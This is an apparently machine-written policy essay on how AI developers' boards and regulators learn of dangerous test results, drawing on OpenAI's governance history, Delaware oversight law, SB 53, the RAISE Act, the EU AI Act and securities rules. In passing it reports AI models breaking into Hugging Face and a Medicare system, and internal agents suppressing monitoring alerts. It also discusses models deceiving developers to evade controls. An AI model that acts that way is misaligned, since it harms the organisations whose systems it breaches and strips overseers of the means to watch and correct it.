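If that account is right, the directors depended on luck for news about the company's most powerful model. The account doesn't establish that Altman lied about the three additions, since he could have misunderstood what the safety board had decided. He or others also may not have known at first that Microsoft had skipped the review for the Indian test. Both episodes concern how a safety review was handled, and neither shows that OpenAI knew GPT-4 had a dangerous ability and hid it.

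### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. Between December 2023 and March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, not the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. The firm found that they had acted within their powers, but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

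This finding is good evidence against the popular theory that the directors fired Altman because they had found a frightening new model. It is weaker evidence that he told them everything they needed to know. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he says about safety reviews without thinking that any particular product is unsafe. WilmerHale also found that the board's announcement, with its complaint about candour, accurately gave the directors' reasons. That establishes what the directors believed, but the summary doesn't say whether they were right.

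After the review, Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

### What sworn testimony added

Many of the same people testified under oath in spring 2026 in Musk's lawsuit. Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the company's charitable purpose, and his lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's honesty. Musk owns a competing AI business, so he stood to benefit if the attack succeeded.

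Toner testified by video that no single event had caused the firing. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist and director, confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors (Geo News, 2026, *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker*). He later signed the letter asking for Altman's return, which he said in court was an attempt to save the company from destruction.

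Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the most specific new evidence. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, since Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made the same allegation about that model. A corporate governance expert called by Musk's side testified that a board could not accept such conduct if Molo's facts were right, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

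Murati's testimony concerns what Altman told another executive rather than the directors, but it still matters to the board. When a chief executive misinforms his technology chief about a safety review, the directors lose one of the few people who could have corrected him. Directors who talk only to the chief executive also can't detect when he tells other people something different. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

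Altman rejected the accusations in general terms, telling the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when Molo pressed him on what former directors had said, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations. That was sensible for a witness facing a hostile lawyer, but it meant he didn't respond in detail to much of the directors' testimony.

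The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle what Altman told his directors. The testimony makes it fairly likely that OpenAI's board got incomplete information about safety reviews in 2022 and 2023. Three people who had worked closely with Altman described similar behaviour under oath, though all three had taken part in the effort to remove him or contributed evidence to it.

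### Two employees who warned about monitoring

In a more recent case, warnings reached executives and perhaps went no higher. On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the company added no new security measures, according to the syndicated version on the Indian news site DT Next.

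The newspaper had seen messages, so its account doesn't rely only on employees' memories. But the employees were anonymous, the article doesn't name the executives who replied, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took all safety concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had slowed some development to improve security. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. In the quoted passages, he doesn't dispute that the emails exist.

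This helps explain why OpenAI was slow to notice what its models had done. By this account, executives put the release date first even though they knew that some staff considered the monitoring inadequate. Their motive was speed, so this wasn't strategic ignorance in the strict sense, but the result was similar, because a company that monitors its tests poorly has fewer incidents to report.

No public record shows that the board heard the warnings, and the article never mentions the directors. OpenAI employees told the Times that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. He may therefore not have known about the warnings either. It is also unclear when he learned of the Medicare breach. OpenAI had set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline after the WilmerHale review, but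 there is no public information on whether the two employees used it.

The same article describes how OpenAI received bad news from outsiders. In July a security company called Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems, and Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another group got $500 for reporting a flaw that could expose a user's private chats on a compromised device. Employees with warnings of their own could see from these cases how the company might respond to them.

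### What OpenAI's directors can demand

A director of a Delaware company has a legal right to inspect its records for any purpose reasonably related to the director's role. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so an individual director can ask for the logs of a hacking test and go to court if executives refuse. But the director may not know that the test took place.

OpenAI's directors have had additional powers since the company restructured in October 2025. Its original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a business that has to balance its mission against profit. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general to get him to accept this arrangement. The memorandum allows the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require safeguards and even halt a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter,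 isn't a director of the business but can attend its board meetings and receive the same safety information as its directors.

This power is serious, but it depends on executives or staff below them telling the committee what they've found. A power over releases also does little about a model that causes harm during training or internal use. The memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources. In November 2025, a coalition of critics doubted that a handful of part-time directors could do the job, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company.

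Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for appointing another director who served only the Foundation.

Because the boards overlap, most of the Foundation's directors hear any news that reaches the board of the business. But the Foundation is supposed to supervise the business, and nine of its directors would be judging their own decisions. Some also have commercial ties. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Altman, Brockman and a director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum. Taylor, who chairs the board, runs a company that is an OpenAI partner.

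Christiano's appointment could help more than one would expect from the number of seats. He used to lead research at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend, so he can read a test report and notice what is missing. That reduces the chief executive's advantage in knowledge. It could also make executives more guarded, as Adams and Ferreira's model would predict, depending on how much information the directors can get without them.

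### Anthropic's trust and its share listing

Anthropic lets outsiders choose some of its directors through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, the trust would elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority, and the company would have to notify it before taking certain actions that could significantly change the business. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

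The trust makes it less likely that share ownership will lead directors to favour a quick release. But the trustees mainly choose directors, who still depend on Anthropic's staff for information. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly addressed this problem by letting employees report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to update the board on substantial cases. Complaints about that official could go directly to a director.

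Anthropic also became subject to federal rules for listed companies when it listed its shares in November 2026. A listed company must have procedures for getting important information to its senior executives in time for them to decide whether investors need to know. The chief executive and finance chief must certify in each quarterly and annual report that these procedures exist. An audit committee of independent directors must also accept anonymous complaints from employees, although the rule covers only complaints about accounting and auditing.

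Congress wrote these rules to protect investors, so they apply to a dangerous capability only to the extent that it affects the company's finances. A test result that would delay Anthropic's main product for six months almost certainly matters to investors, but a result suggesting that a small internal model could help someone make a pathogen might not, at least until someone used the model for that purpose.

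A stock market listing also gives managers more reason to delay bad news, because it lets them sell their shares easily. Insider trading law discourages this, since a manager who sells while withholding an important test result from the market may be committing a crime.

### Founders who control the votes

Directors have much less power over a founder who controls most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry extra votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Musk controls SpaceX, which now owns his AI business, xAI. According to Geo News, Altman cited SpaceX at the trial as a successful company whose founder had made his control permanent.

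Such a founder can replace directors who oppose him. By Adams and Ferreira's reasoning, he may be more willing to talk to them because they can advise him but can't do much to stop him. His board might hear about a dangerous model sooner than OpenAI's would, but be unable to do more than argue or resign. Anyone who wants such information acted on at these companies probably has to rely more on regulators.

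Page and Brin still control the votes at Alphabet but, unlike Zuckerberg, they no longer run their company. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could therefore still lose his job for keeping something from them.

Political pressure may produce more formal structures. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for a board committee, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to pass employees' anonymous safety reports on to their directors.

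### The duty to find out

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information, so they can't protect themselves by never asking for it. Judge William Allen set out this rule in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle allegations that included paying doctors for referrals. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule ten years later in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors break it if they make no attempt to create such a system, or if they create one and consciously ignore it.

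This rule had little effect for a long time, until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had been contaminated with the bacterium listeria and had killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for hearing about it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court still let the case go ahead, because safe food was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

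A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed and killed 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and didn't discuss it regularly, and management reported on safety only when it chose to. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company.

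By the same logic, safety would seem to be mission critical for a company that mostly sells frontier models, and a board with no regular way of hearing about dangerous test results would be legally vulnerable. OpenAI's directors are less vulnerable because they have a safety committee, so a shareholder would have to argue that they received a clear warning and deliberately did nothing. That argument would be easier to make about events after July 2026, when everyone at the company knew about the Hugging Face incident.

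The 2023 McDonald's decision fits the New York Times account more closely. Shareholders sued the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers, meaning senior executives, have a duty of oversight in their own areas, including a duty to report serious warning signs to the chief executive or the board. An AI developer's head of security therefore has a legal duty to pass on serious warnings about security. He doesn't have to forward every concern, and a court would hold him liable only for bad faith, so an executive who honestly thought a warning was exaggerated would probably not be liable.

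Few shareholders win such cases. Allen called the claim possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. Shareholders have to show that directors or officers knowingly failed in their duty, and carelessness isn't enough, even when the consequences are terrible. They must usually show this at the start of the case, before they can question anyone, so they rely on board minutes and similar papers. Courts are also more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a business risk that went badly. Laws that require AI developers to report dangers may therefore strengthen a shareholder's case, because failing to report a danger would then be illegal.

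The claim also belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. Shareholders can take over only by showing that the directors couldn't judge the matter fairly, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. In the McDonald's case, the court ruled that Fairhurst had a duty to report upward. Five weeks later, it found that the directors had responded to the harassment once they knew of it and were therefore fit to decide whether McDonald's should sue him, so it dismissed the shareholders' case.

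## Legal duties to tell regulators

Three laws require AI developers to give governments information about their most powerful models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Their reporting rules mostly cover harm that has already happened and models that are about to go on sale. A dangerous result in an internal test usually falls into neither category, so a developer can often legally wait months before telling any regulator.

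### Who must tell whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shares much of its wording with SB 53.

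Both state laws apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, to train a model. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

The EU's AI Act is binding. One way to comply with it is to follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Most leading developers signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

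| Duty | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: incident report | Developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | Large developer tells the same office | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | $1 million per violation |
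| New York: incident report | Developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | A critical safety incident | 72 hours from concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has happened; 24 hours as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| New York: summary of risk from internal use | Large developer tells the same office | As in California | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts | As above |
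| Both states: ban on misleading statements | Applies to statements to anyone | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it | None | As for each state's other duties |
| EU: notice of a model | Developer tells the European Commission | The model meets the systemic-risk condition, or the developer knows that it will | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
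| EU: model report | Developer tells the Commission's AI Office | Putting a model on the market | Before it goes on the market | As above |
| EU: serious incident report | Developer tells the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" under the act; two to 15 days under the code | As above |

The EU fines are for breaking the act, since signing the code is voluntary. In both states, the penalty clause covers only large developers, so neither law sets a fine for a smaller company that trains a frontier model and fails to report a critical safety incident, even though it is required to.

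Developers have little reason to fear that these reports will reach their rivals. California receives them through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and both states exempt them from public records requests.

### One test result under three laws

Suppose on 1 March 2027 a large developer tests a model and finds that it can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The model has harmed no one, and the developer never releases it, although its engineers use it to write code. The day before the test, the developer sent both states its latest summary of risk from internal use.

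None of the three laws clearly requires the developer to report this result straight away.

In California, the result isn't a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive anyone, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply. The developer also never has to publish a transparency report, which California requires when a company makes a model available to others. Giving the model to an outside organisation for testing doesn't count as making it available.

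The remaining duty is the summary of risk from internal use, which is next due around 28 May, 88 days after the test. It should include the test result if the developer considered that result when assessing the risk. The developer may choose a reasonable longer schedule if it tells the state in writing.

Even this duty has gaps, because SB 53 doesn't define internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a developer could argue that a model still in testing is in development, not in use. That argument is weak here, because engineers already work with the model. The developer could also argue that the test showed what criminals might do with a released model, which is not a risk from internal use. But an employee could misuse the model too, so an honest assessment of internal use should cover the result.

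A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess risk from internal use. But developers write their own frameworks and can promise fewer assessments than a regulator would like.

The answer would be nearly the same under New York's law, though it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. The law also requires large developers to register with the state, but the registration lists the company's owners and contacts, not its models.

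The ban on misleading statements may matter more than any of these deadlines. The developer can stay silent about the virus result between summaries, but it can't announce that none of its models could help someone make a biological weapon. If it sends the state a summary of biological risks that deliberately leaves out the worst result, the summary is probably misleading. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith doesn't break the ban, which protects a developer that honestly thought the result was a fluke.

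### Whether an unreleased model counts in Europe

In the EU, the developer may have to reveal that the model exists long before the test. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives it two weeks to give notice after it learns that the model will meet the systemic-risk condition. According to the act's introduction, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, developers can know this before training ends because they set aside the computing power in advance. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so it needn't mention viruses.

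These rules may not cover a model that the developer never releases. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The developer could claim that this exclusion covers its virus model.

Kwon and Casper give the best reply, which draws on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the act. Under this recital, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying it for the developer's own use. A model that engineers use every day, with access to the company's code and tools, would therefore usually be covered. The recital exempts some models that companies use purely internally, but models with systemic risk should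 always be subject to the relevant obligations.

This seems the better reading for a model in daily use. It is much less convincing for one that only testers have used. Recitals also don't create duties by themselves, though they help courts interpret a law.

Even if the model is covered, the AI Office may never get a detailed report on it. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), developers must submit a model report before placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that when a model is used only internally, European officials mainly see the developer's safety framework, which describes in general terms how the developer manages risk.

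The framework could still give the AI Office some warning, because it must include an estimate of when the developer expects to build a model more dangerous than any it already has. If the virus result seriously undermines the framework, the developer must reassess and update it, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. But the developer decides whether the result is that serious, and the code sets no fixed deadline for finishing the reassessment.

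### What counts as an incident

The two state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

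A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

By this definition, OpenAI probably didn't have to report the Medicare breach to California. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The Hugging Face breach probably didn't cause enough harm to qualify either. To argue that OpenAI had to report either breach, someone would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and breaking into somebody else's server is not enough to show that.

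OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, which comes closer to the definition. An agent that did this deceptively during ordinary work would meet the definition if its behaviour also showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The developer has to make that judgement first and has an obvious reason to decide that the risk was small.

SB 53's introduction states that timely incident reports will help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public. But the duty to report applies only after harm or deception, so such a capability can emerge without triggering it.

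Had the Medicare breach been a critical safety incident, California's 15-day limit, running from 12 August, would have expired on 27 August and New York's 72-hour limit on 15 August, both well before OpenAI's email of 10 September. New York's deadline is also harder to postpone because it starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A company can't delay it by continuing to check a report it already believes. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and SB 53 doesn't specify how sure the developer must be.

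Neither deadline would have helped the Medicare agency directly, because both laws require developers to report ordinary incidents to a state office and neither requires them to warn the victim.

The European rules cover more events. A serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The code gives developers two days to report a disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that these duties apply throughout a model's life. The theft of an unreleased model's weights could therefore be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

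### How much an incident report must explain

California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use. The European code calls for much more, including, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the chain of events, who was affected, the model's part in the incident, the root cause, and what the developer has done in response. The developer then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

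Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, advise California in *Trust but Verify* to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how officials should sort the reports by urgency. They expect incidents to become more common as models improve.

The report's general approach is to let developers design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check developers' claims. This is a sensible standard for judging SB 53, and the law's rules on reporting incidents fall short of it. An official who receives a date and a short description learns that something happened but can do little to check the developer's account of why. Some of the people behind the report have since joined organisations with a stake in these rules, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California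 office that receives the incident reports. Their advice should be read carefully for that reason, though these ties don't obviously bias it in one direction.

California's legislators would probably have to change the law to make developers report dangerous test results. A state department will recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions each year, but not to its definition of "critical safety incident." New York may be able to move faster, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. It is unclear whether this power lets the office require developers to report every crossed capability threshold, and a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

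### What a periodic summary should contain

For the virus model, the most important duty in the two state laws is to summarize the risk from internal use. This duty is also the vaguest, because neither law lists what a summary must include.

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a proposed federal law. One of their main criticisms is that a three-month interval suits products released in distinct versions, while internal models can change every day. A developer might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on company code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model might be much more capable than the one the developer assessed. If the developer treats each change as minor, its own rules may never require an earlier update.

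They also object that neither state law defines "extensive" internal use, which they treat as the point at which duties begin. This somewhat overstates the problem. The word "extensively" appears in the list of things a developer's framework must describe, but the duty to send summaries refers only to "internal use", so a developer can't avoid sending one just by claiming that its use wasn't extensive.

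Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, tried to fill in the missing contents. They propose that developers disclose information in four categories:

- Capabilities: how internal models differ from public ones, including any sudden improvement in areas such as hacking, and how much of the company's computing power they use.
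- Usage: which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: how the developer monitors the models, and whether it has tested if they can fool the monitors.
- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

They suggest reporting some test scores after every major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. This would help with Kwon and Casper's problem, although the developer would still decide which updates are major. The two tests they recommend measure AI research and software engineering, so the scores wouldn't show that a model can help make a virus. The item on sudden improvements would show this if the developer treated biology as a relevant area.

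Charnock and colleagues take the developers' objections seriously. A competitor could learn from these details where a company is spending its computing power, and a model or an attacker could use a description of the safeguards to get around them. They propose publishing only a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence. This addresses most of the concern about competitors, since the states already promise confidentiality.

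The paper acknowledges that it doesn't deal with the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads, but argues that finding a dangerous practice early is ultimately in the developer's own interest. This is often true when a flaw could damage the company, but less often when strangers would suffer most of the harm. A fixed list of questions would help in those cases, because a developer hiding a danger would have to leave an answer blank or give a false one. At present, it can write a vague summary and may still comply.

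### Eight minutes of revenue

Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine per violation, about every eight minutes. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation equals about 24 minutes of revenue. The EU's fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.95 billion, or 11 days of revenue, although the Commission would calculate it from the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company earned less.

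The American fines are small relative to Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue, but the company's gain from staying silent is the profit it would lose by reporting a bad test. Most of the revenue comes from models already on sale, and customers would keep paying for those whether or not Anthropic reported the test.

Suppose reporting delays the launch of a different model by a month and puts off $600 million in sales. Serving those customers would have cost $400 million, and the company later recovers half of the remaining $200 million. Staying silent therefore saves the company $100 million, a sixth of the delayed sales. For a model that will never go on sale, the benefit of silence is whatever the company gains from using it without interruption, such as faster research, which doesn't appear as revenue.

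In the earlier invented example, telling cost a developer a net $300 million, while silence, with a 20% chance of discovery, had an expected cost of $200 million. A $1 million fine raises that expected cost to $200.2 million, so the developer still keeps quiet. The state would need to add $500 million, or 500 maximum fines, to the loss from discovery before silence cost as much as telling. SB 53 sets its limit "per violation" but doesn't specify whether a report that is 30 days late counts as one violation or 30.

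A $1.95 billion fine would easily change a developer's decision about whether to report, but the EU rules don't clearly require it to report a dangerous test result from an unreleased model. The American rules come closer to requiring this, but their fines are smaller.

The small size of the fines matters less if reporting does a developer little harm, which may be true of a confidential summary. Neither state law lets officials halt a model based on a summary. California's clause on sharing information with other agencies mentions incident reports and employee reports, but not these summaries. New York may pass them to other government bodies, so a developer there has more reason to fear that a summary will reach someone who can stop its work.

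### Costs beyond the fine

A developer that breaks these laws can face more than a fine. California's unfair competition law allows the attorney general to treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice. A court can then order the company to change how it operates, which could cost much more than $1 million. A lawsuit also lets the state demand internal messages, including those about matters the developer never reported.

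Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model, examine it or order its recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For a company with customers across the EU, a recall of its best product would do more harm than most fines. A developer has less to fear from these powers if the model has never been on sale, though a demand for information could still reveal it.

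California's November lawsuit against OpenAI shows why SB 53's narrow definition of an incident doesn't always protect a developer. The suit cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53, so the state can pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach without proving that the breach was a critical safety incident. That doesn't mean OpenAI had to report the breach when it happened, and the lawsuit came four months later, too late to serve as an early warning.

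The Midas Project was able to allege a breach of SB 53 because OpenAI's framework was public. Outsiders would find it much harder to spot that a company had failed to file an incident report or a confidential summary.

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law requires the office to combine the figures and remove names, so readers won't learn which developer reported what. A low number could mean that few incidents happened, that developers failed to report them, or that events like the Medicare breach didn't meet the definition.

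### What a stock market listing adds

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it also became answerable to public investors for what it tells them. American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important to their decisions, but it doesn't require them to disclose every important fact as soon as they learn it.

The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* in 2024. Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur kind used by ships. An international limit on sulphur was due to reduce demand for that fuel, and Macquarie didn't discuss it in its reports to investors. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued.

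The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that silence alone doesn't break Rule 10b-5, the main rule shareholders use to sue for fraud, but a half-truth can. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to the parents is an omission, while telling them only that they had dessert is a half-truth.

After the virus test, a listed developer's position would depend on what it chose to tell investors.

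| What the company tells investors | Its position under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about its unreleased models | No liability for silence alone |
| A future model could prove too dangerous to release, when one already has | Possibly a misleading half-truth |
| None of its models has reached a dangerous level in biology | False |

Shareholders would also have to show that the fact was important to investors and that the company misled them knowingly or with extreme recklessness.

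Shareholders sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a warning that something "could" happen. In 2018 its staff found a bug in the Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Alphabet kept quiet and then told investors that the risks it faced hadn't materially changed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. The settlement was 350 times California's maximum fine of $1 million, although the bug was far less dangerous than a model that can help make a virus.

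The same reasoning applies to statements about unreleased models outside formal filings. For example, the Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might hold back models. If a listed company said this after shelving its next main product, "might" could mislead investors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic had shelved such a product.

A prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it first sells them shares, must meet a stricter standard than Rule 10b-5 sets. Under a separate 1933 law, investors can sue if the prospectus omits an important fact that the rules required it to include, even if the omission made nothing else misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The prospectus must describe the company's main risks and any known uncertainty reasonably likely to have a material effect on its income. If Anthropic knew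 before the listing that a test result would probably stop a major launch, it had to consider whether its prospectus should cover this.

Once listed, a company must keep describing known uncertainties of that kind in its regular reports. Shareholders can't use Rule 10b-5 to sue over a pure omission from those reports, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can still act. The company must also announce certain events separately within four business days. These include a cybersecurity incident that the company considers material, which would probably cover the theft of a valuable model's weights, but they don't include a frightening test result.

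## Lighter treatment for developers that report themselves

A regulator can reduce penalties for developers that report their own violations, rather than trying to catch every violation itself. Tax, competition and environmental authorities all do this for people who come forward before they are caught. Reduced penalties could also encourage AI developers to report, but only if those that stay silent face a real chance of being caught and the fine is a large part of what they fear. It isn't clear that either condition holds for dangerous test results.

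### Charging slightly less than the expected fine

The economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how a regulator should treat people who report themselves. Suppose a violator who says nothing pays a fine F if the regulator catches it, which happens with probability q. Silence then costs q × F on average. If the regulator charges self-reporters an amount r, a violator that cares only about money reports when

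r < q × F

If the fine is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 20%, a violator who stays silent pays 20 on average, so reducing the fine to 19 for self-reporting is enough to get violators to report themselves.

This hardly weakens deterrence. Before the offer, breaking the rule was profitable only for someone who gained more than 20 from it. Now the threshold is 19, so the offer changes the decision only for those who gain between 19 and 20, and the regulator can shrink that group by charging 19.9. The discount looks much bigger than it is because 19 is 81% less than the fine but only 5% less than what the violator already expected to pay.

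Out of 100 violations, the regulator now hears about all 100 instead of 20, and collects 1,900 instead of 2,000. Kaplow and Shavell point to two advantages: the regulator needn't spend money detecting people who have already reported, and violators pay a small, certain amount instead of risking a large one. Robert Innes later added that a prompt report lets somebody limit the damage, which is probably the main benefit for AI. Services Australia could have fixed its portal four weeks earlier if OpenAI had reported the breach on the day its security team documented it.

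The regulator still has to look for violators who stay silent. If it stopped looking, q would fall to zero and nobody would confess and pay 19.

### When the discount doesn't work

If the fine is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 0.1%, silence costs a developer 0.1 on average, so it will report itself only if the penalty for doing so is lower than that. The regulator may get reports by charging almost nothing, but violators still have little to fear. To bring the expected cost back to 20, the fine would have to be 20,000.

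In practice, the chance of getting caught also varies between violators, and the regulator doesn't know each violator's chance. Suppose three violators have chances of 5%, 20% and 50%.

| Charge for reporting | Who reports | Average amount violators expect to pay |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | Nobody | 25 |
| 49 | The one with a 50% chance | 24.7 |
| 19 | The ones with a 20% or 50% chance | 14.3 |
| 4 | All three | 4 |

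To hear from the violator that is best at hiding, the regulator has to give the other two a large discount they didn't need.

A bigger problem for AI is that a report can cause losses other than the fine, such as a lawsuit or a delayed launch. Call these losses D, and suppose the developer suffers them whether it reports or gets caught. It then reports only if r + D is less than q × (F + D), which means

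r < q × F − (1 − q) × D

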